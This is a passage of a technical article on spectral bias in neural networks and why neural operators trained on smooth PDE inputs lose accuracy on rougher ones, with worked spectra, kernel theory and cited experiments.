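# Spectral bias and distribution shift: why a model trained on smooth inputs can fail on rougher test inputs

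## What makes an input function smooth or rough, and what is a sampling rule?

Neural networks can replace the numerical programs that solve differential equations. A researcher trains the network on solved examples, each pairing an input function with its solution. The input may be a forcing (the source term or outside push in the equation) or a starting state. The trained network then approximates solutions for new inputs with a small fraction of the usual computation. The training inputs usually come from a random generator set to one level of smoothness, and a network that does very well on new inputs from that generator can do badly on more jagged ones.

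Accuracy can drop sharply when test inputs are rougher than the training inputs. In *Physics-Informed Laplace Neural Operator for Solving Partial Differential Equations*, Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a purely data-driven solver on 25 smooth starting states of a reaction–diffusion equation, which describes a substance that spreads and reacts at once. The error was around 1% of the size of the true solution on test states as smooth as the training states, but 33.6% on strongly oscillating ones. Twenty-five examples is very few, but the same type of solver, trained on 200 smooth examples of Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid motion), still had an error of 23.6% on oscillating states. This type of solver can learn oscillating states, since its error on new ones was roughly 1.1% after training on 100 of them.

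Those inputs were starting states. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, warn of the same failure for forcings when a test forcing concentrates its energy in parts of the spectrum that training barely constrained. Understanding that warning requires a measure of how jagged a function is.

### Modes and spectra

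A function on an interval is a sum of sine and cosine waves. Each wave in the sum is a mode, and its wavenumber $k$ counts its oscillations across the domain. If the function is zero at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1, sines are enough:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} a_k\,\sqrt{2}\,\sin(\pi k x),$$

and $k$ then counts half-waves. The coefficient $a_k$ is the amount of mode $k$ in the function. Low modes fix the broad shape; high modes supply the ripples and corners.

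In a random set of functions, the coefficients vary from draw to draw. When their average is zero, the variance of $a_k$ is the average energy in mode $k$. These variances, as a function of $k$, are the spectrum of the set. The more slowly the spectrum falls as $k$ increases, the rougher the functions are. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) uses two spectra for the forcing $f$ in the Poisson equation, $-u''=f$. The smooth forcing has variance $k^{-4}$ in mode $k$, so the tenth coefficient is typically a hundredth the size of the first. The white forcing has the same variance in every mode.

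A spectrum of $k^{-2}$ lies between the two, and comparing it with $k^{-4}$ shows how much the exponent matters. Take the share of the variance that lies above mode 10:

- For $k^{-4}$ the variances of all modes add up to $\pi^4/90 \approx 1.08232$. The first ten account for 1.08204, which leaves 0.00029, or about 0.03% of the total.
- For $k^{-2}$ the total is $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.6449$ and the first ten modes account for 1.5498. That leaves 0.0952, or about 5.8%.

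The share of variance in the high modes is about 218 times larger for the rougher set than for the smoother one. The difference is also visible in a plot. Differentiation multiplies the coefficient of mode $k$ by $\pi k$, so it multiplies the variance by $\pi^2k^2$. The variance of the slope is therefore finite for a $k^{-4}$ spectrum but infinite for a $k^{-2}$ spectrum, where every mode adds the same amount. Gaussian draws with the $k^{-2}$ spectrum are, up to scale, Brownian bridges, which are continuous random walks pinned to zero at both ends, with no definite slope anywhere.

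### Gaussian random fields

A sampling rule is a procedure for drawing random input functions. The usual choice is a Gaussian random field, a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. If the mean is zero, the covariance, which describes how the values at two points vary together, determines everything else about the field, including its spectrum. Subedi and Tewari (2025), in *Operator Learning*, name three common covariances: the squared-exponential, one built from the Laplacian, and the Matérn.

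The squared-exponential covariance is

$$C(x_1,x_2)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right).$$

Values at points much closer together than the length scale $l$ are nearly equal, and values several length scales apart are nearly independent. In *Learning the Solution Operator of Parametric Partial Differential Equations with Physics-Informed DeepONets*, Wang, Wang and Perdikaris (2021) used this rule with $l=0.2$ for ordinary inputs and $l=0.01$ for what they called extremely irregular ones. The rule is still a standard choice, and *A Physics-informed Multi-resolution Neural Operator* (2025), for example, uses it.

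On a long domain, the variance at $k$ full waves per unit length is proportional to $l\exp(-2\pi^2l^2k^2)$. At five waves per unit length, the variance is about three billionths of its value at $k=0$ when $l=0.2$, but 95% of that value when $l=0.01$. For any length scale $l$, the spectrum eventually falls faster than any power of $k$, and every draw is infinitely differentiable, so functions drawn with a small $l$ vary rapidly but have no true corners.

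True jaggedness comes from a covariance with a power-law spectrum:

$$C=\sigma^2(-\Delta+\tau^2)^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the Laplacian, which in one dimension is the second derivative. Applying $-\Delta$ to $\sin(\pi kx)$ multiplies it by $\pi^2k^2$, so the variance of mode $k$ is

$$\sigma^2(\pi^2k^2+\tau^2)^{-\alpha}.$$

(On a periodic interval, where whole waves must fit, $4\pi^2$ takes the place of $\pi^2$.) Far above $k=\tau/\pi$ the variance falls as $k^{-2\alpha}$, so $\alpha=2$ gives the $k^{-4}$ of the worked example and $\alpha=1$ gives a slower fall, $k^{-2}$. Below $\tau/\pi$ the spectrum is close to flat, so $\tau$ sets where the fall begins, and $1/\tau$ acts as a length scale. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) measure roughness the same way in *Into the danger zone*, whose theory covers tests on rougher inputs than those in training. A test set is rougher when the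 variances of its modes decay more slowly.

In $d$ dimensions, the variances have a finite sum only if the exponent $\alpha$ is greater than $d/2$. This is why the two-dimensional experiments in *Controlling Statistical, Discretization, and Truncation Errors in Learning Fourier Linear Operators* (2024) use an exponent of 2, the smallest whole number allowed.

The Matérn covariance describes the same family with different parameters. Its smoothness parameter $\nu$ corresponds to $\alpha-d/2$ and its correlation length $\ell$ to $\sqrt{2\nu}/\tau$. Experimenters often change both at once. *Inverse Born series based neural operators* (2026), on recovering an object from the waves it scatters, tests its model on smoother fields with $\nu=2.5$ and a longer correlation length of 0.6. The model did better on these than on fields like its training data, but the test cannot separate the effects of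 $\nu$ and $\ell$.

### Roughness and fluctuation strength

Fluctuation strength is the overall size of an input's variations about its mean. The parameter $\sigma$ controls only this strength. Doubling $\sigma$ multiplies the variance of every mode by four, so the shares of variance above mode 10 stay at 0.03% and 5.8%. We name strength separately because its effect depends on the equation. In the Poisson equation, doubling the forcing doubles the solution without changing its shape. Burgers' equation contains the product $u\,\partial u/\partial x$, so a doubled starting state steepens faster and evolves into a different shape.

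The other parameters are less clean.

| Change to the sampling rule | Roughness | Fluctuation strength |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $\sigma$ | No change | Rises |
| Lower $l$ | Rises | Same variance at each point, but more variation within each function |
| Raise $\tau$ | Rises | Falls |
| Lower $\alpha$ | Rises | Rises |

Changing one parameter alone can also change the size of the inputs enormously. For Burgers' equation, Wang and colleagues drew starting states with covariance $25^2(-\Delta+5^2)^{-4}$ on a periodic unit interval. Lowering only $\alpha$, from 4 to 2, would multiply the variance of the first mode by $(4\pi^2+25)^2$, or roughly 4,200, so the test would mostly measure the response to huge inputs. Resetting $\sigma$ whenever another parameter changes avoids this, and some published recipes already do so for $\tau$. *Multiwavelet-based Operator Learning for Differential Equations*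 (2021) uses starting states with covariance $7^4(-\Delta+7^2)^{-2.5}$ for a water-wave problem. The prefactor here is $\tau^4$, which, with that exponent and on a long interval, keeps the variance at each point steady as $\tau$ changes.

Changing the length scale $l$ can also change how much each input varies, as it did in the opening example. Kim and colleagues used a periodic relative of the squared-exponential covariance, $\sigma^2\exp(-2\sin^2(\pi(x-x'))/l^2)$, and reduced $l$ from 5.0 in training to 0.5 in the test while holding $\sigma$ at 0.2. If we expand this covariance in modes, the constant mode holds about 96% of the variance at $l=5.0$, so a typical training input is almost a flat line at a random height. At $l=0.5$ the constant mode holds only 21%. The typical variation of an input about its own average therefore grows from about 0.04 to about 0.18, although $\sigma$ is unchanged.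 The share of variance in modes with three or more full waves also grows, from about three millionths to 20%. The 33.6% error therefore comes from both rougher inputs and larger variation, and the experiment does not measure how much each contributed.

The literature's terminology adds to the confusion. The 2021 multiwavelet paper, which also includes an early experiment on training and testing with different "sampling rules", describes varying the fluctuations of the input. Its parameter $\lambda$ controls how often the input fluctuates, and the inputs approach Brownian motion as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Changing $\lambda$ therefore changes the input's roughness in the sense used here.

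### Learning a map between functions

An operator maps one function to another, such as a forcing to the solution of an equation. Operator learning estimates such a map from examples. Subedi and Tewari treat it as a regression problem. A sampling rule $\mu$ supplies input functions, the true operator supplies the matching outputs, and the learner searches a chosen class of models for one that is close to the true operator on average over $\mu$. For the Poisson equation, the true operator multiplies mode $k$ of the forcing by $1/(\pi^2k^2)$.

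An in-distribution test draws new inputs from $\mu$, while an out-of-distribution test draws them from another rule $\mu'$. Dong and Cheng point out that, in this setting, a shift from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ changes how much weight each part of the spectrum gets.

Neural networks built for this task go by the name of neural operators, and two designs recur throughout the field. The Fourier neural operator, or FNO, works on whole functions, layer by layer. In the account of Kovachki, Lanthaler and Stuart (2024), in *Operator Learning*, one layer turns a function $v$ into

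$$\rho\big(Wv(x)+b+\mathcal{F}^{-1}(R_k\,\mathcal{F}v(k))(x)\big).$$

The layer takes the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ of $v$, multiplies the coefficients at each wavenumber $k$ by a trained matrix $R_k$, and transforms back. It then adds a trained linear function of $v$ at the same point, $Wv(x)+b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\rho$ to the sum. In practice, the layer has matrices $R_k$ only up to a cut-off wavenumber $k_{\max}$, which limits what its Fourier part can do with rough inputs. A first layer, applied point by point, maps the input to more channels, and a last one maps the result to the output.

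DeepONet, the other design, splits the work between two ordinary networks:

$$G(u)(y)=\sum_{j=1}^{q} b_j\big(u(x_1),\dots,u(x_m)\big)\,t_j(y).$$

The branch network takes the values of the input function at $m$ fixed points, called sensors, and returns $q$ numbers $b_j$. The trunk network takes the location $y$ where the solution is evaluated and returns $q$ numbers $t_j(y)$. Every prediction is a weighted sum of the same $q$ trunk functions, and only the weights $b_j$ depend on the input function. The sensors must be close enough together to capture the input function's oscillations. Wang and colleagues used 100 sensors at $l=0.2$ and 200 at $l=0.01$.

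In two papers, DeepONets trained at $l=0.2$ were less accurate on rougher inputs. The one in *Phase-Field DeepONet* (2023), a model of pattern formation, agreed closely with the true solution on a smoother input ($l=0.5$) but made errors at the sharp corners of a rougher one ($l=0.1$). In *φ-DeepONet* (2026), a variant for solutions with jumps, predictions got worse as the length scale shrank but stayed stable when the mean of the inputs moved, which changes neither roughness nor fluctuation strength.

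The usual score for all these models is relative error,

$$\frac{\lVert \hat u-u\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert},$$

where $\hat u$ is the prediction, $u$ the true output, and the norm is usually the L2 norm, the root-mean-square size. Kovachki and colleagues also give versions with a small constant in the denominator, which guards against division by an output close to zero.

Relative error makes strong and weak inputs comparable, but it depends heavily on the spectrum. Suppose the task is to return the input unchanged, and a model reproduces modes 1 to 10 perfectly but outputs nothing above them. By the sums worked out earlier, its typical relative error is $\sqrt{0.000265}$, or 1.6%, on inputs with a $k^{-4}$ spectrum, and 24% on inputs with a $k^{-2}$ spectrum. If the task is instead to solve the Poisson equation, the two errors are about 0.01% and 0.12%, because the equation damps mode $k$ by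 $1/(\pi^2k^2)$ and so the true solution contains very little of the missing modes. The error still rises about twelvefold, but few users would notice.

### Two meanings of "frequency"

Much of the theory here concerns spectral bias, the tendency of a network to learn the low-frequency parts of its target before the high-frequency parts. "Frequency" has two meanings in that literature, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

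Most of the theory deals with networks that take a few numbers and return a number. The target is then a single function, and a high frequency means that the output changes fast as the input changes. We call this response frequency. In operator learning, the input is itself a function, which can oscillate in space. Its wavenumbers measure how fast it oscillates, and we call this spatial frequency. Ainslie and colleagues contrast studies of ordinary regression, which look at the Fourier coefficients of one target function, with their Poisson problem, where the unknown is a linear map.

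The two can come apart completely. Feed the Poisson equation the forcing $c\,\sin(50\pi x)$, which completes 25 full waves across the interval. The solution is

$$\frac{c}{2500\,\pi^2}\,\sin(50\pi x).$$

The solution at any point changes linearly with $c$. The spatial frequency is high here, but the response frequency is the lowest a non-constant map can have. The opposite case is an operator that computes the average $m$ of its input and returns the constant function $\sin(100m)$. Its inputs can be constant functions, yet the output goes through a full cycle as $m$ rises from 0 to 0.063.

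The solution operator of the Poisson equation is linear, so its output changes at a constant rate along any direction in the space of forcings. If a network trained on it does badly on jagged forcings, the reason cannot be that the operator responds too abruptly to changes in its input.

In a DeepONet, both meanings apply, but to different parts of the model. The trunk network takes a location $y$ as input, so the solution's spatial oscillation is the trunk's response frequency, and theory about ordinary networks applies directly. The branch network takes the sensor values, so a jagged input function is a point in $m$-dimensional space like any other. How hard it is to predict the output at that point depends on how the operator varies around it and on whether the training data include nearby points.

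## Why do neural networks fit low frequencies before high ones?

Each training step changes a network's output at many inputs at once. In common networks, these changes are mostly smooth, so training removes the smooth part of the error quickly and the jagged part slowly. The effect is easiest to study in ordinary regression, where a network fits one function of a few variables. In that setting, "frequency" means response frequency.

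### The first experiments

Two groups reported the effect independently in 2018. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues called it spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019; first version 2018). Xu, Zhang and Xiao called it the frequency principle in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018).

Rahaman and colleagues built a target from ten sine waves with 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 cycles between 0 and 1, each with a random phase. They trained a six-layer network with 256 units per layer to fit the target at 200 evenly spaced points over 80,000 steps. Its units used the ReLU activation, which returns a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Every 100 steps, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and compared each wave's amplitude with its amplitude in the target.

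In one setting, all ten waves had the same amplitude. In another, the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The network fitted the slow waves first both times, even though the 50-cycle wave in the second setting initially contributed about 100 times as much squared error as the 5-cycle wave. This rules out the explanation that training first fits whatever contributes most to the loss.

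In a further test, Rahaman and colleagues trained a network on waves of equal amplitude, then moved its weights a set distance in a random direction and measured how much of each wave remained. On average over 100 directions, the high-frequency waves shrank much more than the low-frequency ones. They concluded that a network needs finely tuned weights to express a high frequency, and that such weights occupy only a small part of the space of possible weights.

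Xu and colleagues used the target $\sin x+2\sin 3x+3\sin 5x$, rounded to multiples of 2, and a network with the smooth, S-shaped activation tanh. Here too, the amplitudes rose with frequency and the network fitted the frequencies in ascending order. These experiments used small networks and artificial targets, but *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) reviews later experiments that found the same order with other architectures, loss functions and optimisers.

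### The kernel explanation

The standard explanation follows the error itself through training. Take a network $f(x,\theta)$ with parameters $\theta$, which should match the values $y_i$ at the training points $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Its squared-error loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

Gradient descent with very small steps approaches a continuous process called gradient flow, $d\theta/dt=-\nabla_\theta L$. By the chain rule, the output at any point $x$ then changes at the rate

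$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x,\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i\big),$$

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x',\theta).$$

The function $K$, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly an error at $x'$ affects the output at $x$ during training. $K$ generally changes as the parameters change, but Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that, with suitably scaled weights, it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

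Now collect the errors at the training points into a vector $u$, with entries $u_i=f(x_i,\theta)-y_i$, and the values $K(x_i,x_j)$ into a matrix. The equation becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-Ku .$$

The matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Its eigenvectors $v_j$ are therefore perpendicular patterns of error, each with $Kv_j=\lambda_jv_j$. If $c_j(t)$ is the amount of pattern $v_j$ in the error at time $t$, then $dc_j/dt=-\lambda_jc_j$, and so

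$$c_j(t)=c_j(0)\,e^{-\lambda_jt}.$$

Each pattern in the error decays independently, at a rate equal to its kernel eigenvalue. Spectral bias appears when the smooth patterns have large eigenvalues and the jagged ones have small eigenvalues. Increasing the step size $\eta$ helps only to a limited extent. Each step multiplies a pattern's coefficient $c_j$ by $1-\eta\lambda_j$, and training becomes unstable if $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so the smoothest patterns limit how fast training can remove the others.

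For a wide two-layer ReLU network with a single input, the review by Xu and colleagues gives training rates with two parts that depend on the frequency $k$. The part from training the output weights falls as $k^{-4}$, and the part from training the weights and biases inside the activation falls as $k^{-2}$. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) analyzes a case with only the $k^{-4}$ part. There, applying the kernel to the error amounts to integrating the error four times, which divides a sine wave by the fourth power of its frequency. After $n$ steps of size $\varepsilon$, training has resolved modes up to about $(\varepsilon n)^{1/4}$, so doubling the highest resolved mode takes 16 times as many steps.

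A target with two modes, 1 and 10, shows how much the rates can differ. Suppose the network's output starts at zero and time is scaled so that the error in mode 1 decays at rate 1. That error falls to 1% of its initial value at time 4.6.

| Eigenvalues fall as | Rate of mode 10 | Error left in mode 10 at time 4.6 | Time for mode 10 to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k^{-2}$ | 0.01 | 95.5% | 460 |
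| $k^{-4}$ | 0.0001 | 99.95% | 46,000 |

These percentages are relative to each mode's size in the target, so making mode 10 ten times larger would not change them. This agrees with the result for rising amplitudes.

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) notes that fixed-kernel analyses establish the bias and its severity but give little guidance on how to modify a finite network to weaken it. Rahaman and colleagues offer an explanation that does not assume infinite width. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the size of its high-frequency components has a bound that depends on the number of linear pieces and the steepest slope. The size of the weights limits the slope, and gradient descent can increase the weights only gradually. In their experiments, the weights grew as the network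 fitted higher frequencies.

### How the training data shape the bias

Nothing in the derivation mentions sine waves. They come in through the positions of the training points. Suppose the points are evenly spaced around a circle and the kernel depends only on the separation between two points, $K(x,x')=\kappa(x-x')$. For any training point $x$,

$$\sum_j\kappa(x-x_j)\,e^{ikx_j}=e^{ikx}\sum_j\kappa(x-x_j)\,e^{-ik(x-x_j)} .$$

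The last sum is the same for every training point, so the wave $e^{ikx}$ is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is a Fourier coefficient of the kernel. A smooth kernel has small high-frequency coefficients, so fast waves have small eigenvalues. On an interval with ends, the waves are only approximate eigenvectors. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) estimated their eigenvalues on a grid of 256 points and reported that they fall polynomially with wavenumber.

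*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) credits two 2019 papers, one by Basri and colleagues and one by Bietti and Mairal, with the first proofs of spectral bias for wide two-layer networks. Those proofs assume uniformly distributed inputs, and later work extended them to uneven ones. If the training points have density $\rho$, the error evolves as

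$$\frac{\partial u(x,t)}{\partial t}=-\int K(x,x')\,u(x',t)\,\rho(x')\,dx' ,$$

which gives errors in crowded regions more weight. The eigenvectors are then no longer pure sine waves. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, summarise what Basri and colleagues found in this case: learning is faster where samples are denser, so partway through training the learned function has higher frequencies there. The kernel rates give a rough idea of the size of the effect. For a wave much shorter than the distance over which the density changes, the decay rate is roughly $\rho k^{-4}$ or $\rho k^{-2}$, up to a constant. A region with 16 times the density would then resolve two or four times the frequency in the same training time.

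The strength of the bias also depends on the shape of the data. Rahaman and colleagues placed a signal with up to 200 cycles along a closed, flower-shaped curve in the plane and trained a network to predict the signal from a point's two coordinates. The network showed the usual bias on a plain circle, but the bias weakened as the number of petals grew. A signal that oscillates quickly along a winding curve can vary slowly as a function of the coordinates the network receives.

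*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) finds that, in the limit of very deep networks and in a linearised regime, the kernel's eigenvectors align with the principal modes of the dataset, the patterns that account for most of its variation. Researchers can choose input features that centre these modes on a nonzero frequency $\mu$, and the network then learns waves close to $\mu$ before slower ones. On this account, networks learn low frequencies first because of how researchers usually represent their inputs.

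Fourier modes stop being a useful description when a network has many input variables. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, point out that one can distinguish at most $N$ waves from $N$ data points, while the number of distinct low-frequency waves grows exponentially with the number of input variables. For images, they follow Rahaman and colleagues and use the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel on the data, ordered from smoothest to most variable. A DeepONet's branch network has the same problem, since it takes 100 or more sensor values as input.

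### Activation functions and initial weights

For a tanh network with one hidden layer, the order depends on the size of the weights. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, showed that frequency $k$ contributes to a unit's gradient roughly in proportion to

$$|\hat f(k)-\hat y(k)|\;e^{-\pi |k|/(2|w|)},$$

where the first factor is the remaining error at that frequency and $w$ is the unit's input weight. If two frequencies, 1 and 2, have equal errors, the exponential factor favours the lower one by 23 to 1 when $w=0.5$. When $w=5$ the advantage shrinks to 1.4 to 1. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the approach to deeper networks, again linking the smoothness of the network to how the loss decays with frequency.

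The experiments fit this formula. In the 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues trained a tanh network to reproduce a photograph from pixel coordinates. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.08, the five lowest-frequency peaks converged in order. With a standard deviation of 1, they converged in no clear order, and the output was very noisy at pixels left out of training.

A different activation function can remove the bias. Hong and colleagues studied the Hat function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. In their simplified model, only the output weights are trainable. With $n$ ReLU units, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows as $n^4$, whereas with suitably scaled Hat units it stays bounded. The ratio grows for ReLU because each unit responds to every input beyond its threshold, so neighbouring units have almost the same effect and together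 change the output smoothly. A narrow Hat unit affects only a short stretch of the input, so it can correct a local error without changing the output elsewhere.

Hong and colleagues then trained all the weights on Rahaman's ten-sine target. The ReLU network's training loss was about $10^{-3}$ after 80,000 passes through the data. The Hat networks reached about $10^{-22}$ after 800 passes, with no visible preference for low frequencies. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation function, because the Hat networks also had larger initial weights and different learning rates, and large initial weights alone can make the low-to-high learning order less distinct. The theorem does isolate that effect, but for a model much simpler than the networks in the experiment. Networks with sine activations still showed spectral bias in Hong and colleagues' tests, so an oscillating activation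 does not always prevent it.

More recent work treats the bias as adjustable. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) uses the kernel account to predict a stronger bias with smooth activations, small learning rates and plain stochastic gradient descent. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews networks that replace fixed activations with trainable one-variable functions. These networks have more nearly equal kernel eigenvalues and fit oscillations sooner, but the flatter spectrum can make training unstable.

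### Classical solvers remove oscillating error first

Many older methods for differential equations work in the opposite order, reducing high-frequency errors before low-frequency ones. The Jacobi method solves an equation on a grid by repeatedly recomputing each value from its neighbours. For the Poisson equation on a grid of $n$ intervals, Xu and colleagues (2019) show that each sweep multiplies the error in mode $k$ by $\cos(k\pi/n)$. With 100 intervals, shrinking the error to 1% of its initial size takes about 9,300 sweeps for mode 1 and 14 for mode 25.

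This order holds only for the lower half of the modes. The factors for $k$ and $n-k$ differ only in sign, so mode 99 decays as slowly as mode 1. The usual fix is damping, which sets the new value to a weighted average of the old value and the Jacobi update. With a weight of two thirds on the update, each sweep cuts the error in every mode above $n/2$ to a third or less. Multigrid solvers use damped sweeps to reduce these errors quickly, and move to coarser grids to remove the remaining error that decays slowly.

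Both methods multiply the error by a matrix at each step. The network's kernel acts like repeated integration, which shrinks high-frequency waves, while the solver's matrix comes from the second derivative, which enlarges them.

Xu and colleagues compared a neural network with the Jacobi method on a Poisson equation whose solution contains several frequencies. The network represented that single solution as a function of $x$. It fitted the lower frequencies first, while the Jacobi method fitted the higher ones first. Training the network and then passing its output to the Jacobi method worked better than either method alone if the switch was well timed. Switching too early left low-frequency error that Jacobi removed slowly, and switching too late meant training the network to reduce high-frequency error that Jacobi could have removed quickly.

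### Image classifiers and other real data

A photograph has thousands of pixel values, so computing a full Fourier transform of a classifier's response is impractical. The 2019 experiments instead measured frequencies along one direction in the space of images, or split the labels into a smoothed part and a remainder. With both methods, the low-frequency part converged first, for small networks on handwritten digits and for the larger VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

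Fridovich-Keil and colleagues developed two more measurements. In one, they blurred the training labels by an amount that oscillated with the length of the image's pixel vector and recorded when the network began to reproduce the oscillation. CIFAR-10 networks learned slow oscillations almost immediately but did not learn the fastest ones within 250 passes through the data. In the other, they followed the network's output along a straight line between two test images and measured how much of its variation was at high frequency.

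In the second measurement, the output's frequency rose during training between images of different classes, as spectral bias predicts, but fell between images of the same class. Networks with higher accuracy had a wider gap between the two frequencies, whether the accuracy came from a better architecture, more data or longer training. The gap also widened on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are more varied, but for some networks the within-class frequency rose as well. A good classifier's output needs to change abruptly at class boundaries and little elsewhere, and a single average frequency doesn't show that difference.

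Wider networks learned a given label oscillation more easily, whereas Hong and colleagues conclude that the bias increases with width. Both can be true because Hong and colleagues measure the ratio between the eigenvalues of the fastest and slowest patterns. A wider ReLU network can represent patterns that oscillate more rapidly and have even smaller eigenvalues, so this ratio can grow even if no existing pattern becomes harder to learn.

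Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also studied how response frequency relates to spatial frequency. They made the label oscillate along one spatial pattern at a time and found that networks learned the oscillation most readily when the pattern had low, but nonzero, spatial frequency. Natural images vary most in these patterns, so the result is consistent with the effect of data density. They could not rule out other causes, such as the small size of high-frequency image components or the convolutional architecture.

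For real data, the kernel account also makes predictions about the number of examples. In kernel regression with $P$ examples, the share of an eigenfunction that the model recovers is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2/P},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a regularisation parameter. A pattern with a hundredth of the eigenvalue therefore needs 100 times as many examples. Calculating the eigenvalues on a real dataset is usually impractical. Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, proved that eigenvalues from an idealised, symmetric dataset still limit what a model can learn from real data, with a correction for the sizes of the target and the pattern on the real examples. Their estimates of the number of examples needed correlated well with results on real datasets. The theorem covers kernel regression, so it applies to neural networks only as far as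 the kernel approximation does.

### Why a bias towards smooth functions can help

A large network can fit the same training points in many ways that differ between those points. In the 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues fitted a step-like function with two networks whose initial weights had standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. Both networks matched the training data. Between the training points, the network with small initial weights stayed close to the target, while the other kept strong fluctuations from its initial output. A bias towards low frequencies makes a network more accurate between training points if the target is mostly low-frequency, as many natural signals are.

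The bias also helps when the data are noisy. Suppose mode $k$ of the target has variance $k^{-4}$, as before, and noise adds a variance of 0.0001 to each mode. Signal and noise are equal at mode 10. A fit that includes only the first three modes has an expected squared error of 0.0078, nearly all from missing signal. With ten modes the error is 0.0013, but with 100 it rises to 0.0100, nearly all from noise. A network that adds modes in ascending order passes near the best cut-off during training, which is one reason stopping early often helps.

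When Xu and colleagues (2018) trained a network on a noisy, rounded sine wave, the test error fell while the network fitted the main wave and rose once it began to fit the high-frequency noise. Rahaman and colleagues found a similar dip in error on handwritten digits. High-frequency noise in the labels hardly affected the best validation score, because the network had learned the digits before it fitted the noise, but low-frequency noise worsened it more.

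*Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical reason for preferring smoothness. Estimating a smooth probability distribution from samples produces about the same error in every Fourier coefficient. The true coefficients shrink at high frequencies, so the high-frequency estimates are mostly noise. The paper describes it as a hypothesis that spectral bias underlies the success of deep learning.

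Whether spectral bias helps depends on the target function. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the bias as useful regularisation in some tasks and a hindrance in scientific ones that need high-frequency solutions. An extreme case is the parity function, the product of inputs that are each $1$ or $-1$, where changing any one input flips the sign of the output. In 2019, Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 random examples of the ten-input version. On the full set of inputs, the spectrum of the network's output was wrong at almost every frequency.

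One explanation for the failure is aliasing, where a fast wave looks like a slow one because the samples are too far apart. At the sample points $0, 0.1, 0.2$ and so on, $\cos(18\pi x)$ and $\cos(2\pi x)$ have the same values. A network with a low-frequency bias will tend to fit the slower wave. If the target is the faster one, the training error can reach zero while the predictions between the sample points are badly wrong.

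## Does the same bias appear when a model maps functions to functions?

Learned solvers often do worst at high wavenumbers, but not always for the same reason as in regression. In regression, a network fits one function, and the network's kernel determines which frequencies it learns first. In operator learning, the training set contains many input functions, and the energy they carry in each mode also affects what the model learns. Ainslie and colleagues studied both effects on the Poisson equation, where a formula gives the correct answer for every mode.

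### The Poisson problem on a grid

They solved $-u''=f$ on a grid of 128 interior points, with $u=0$ at both ends. On the grid, the equation becomes $Au=f$, where $A$ is a matrix that approximates the negative second derivative. The sine modes $v_k$ are eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues

$$\kappa_k=4\cdot129^2\,\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{258}\right).$$

The model has to learn the inverse map, $A^{-1}$, which multiplies mode $k$ of the forcing by a gain of $1/\kappa_k$. For low modes, the gain is close to the continuous equation's $1/(\pi^2k^2)$, so it is about 0.101 for mode 1 and 0.00101 for mode 10.

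In the simplest case, the equation's strong damping of the high modes does not affect how fast a model learns them.

### The learning order of a linear model

Let the model be a single matrix $M$, so that its prediction for a forcing $f$ is $Mf$, and let $\Delta=M-A^{-1}$ be its error. The training forcings have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[ff^\top]$. Half the expected squared error is then

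$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta f\rVert^2=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta ff^\top\Delta^\top\big)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta\Sigma\Delta^\top\big).$$

The training inputs enter this loss only through their covariance. Its gradient with respect to $M$ is $\Delta\Sigma$, so under gradient flow

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=-\Delta\Sigma,\qquad \Delta(t)=\Delta(0)\,e^{-\Sigma t}.$$

The coefficients of the forcing vary independently of each other, which makes each sine mode an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. Its eigenvalue is $\sigma_k^2$, the variance of mode $k$ in the training forcings. Multiplying the solution by $v_k$ on the right gives

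$$\Delta(t)\,v_k=e^{-\sigma_k^2t}\,\Delta(0)\,v_k .$$

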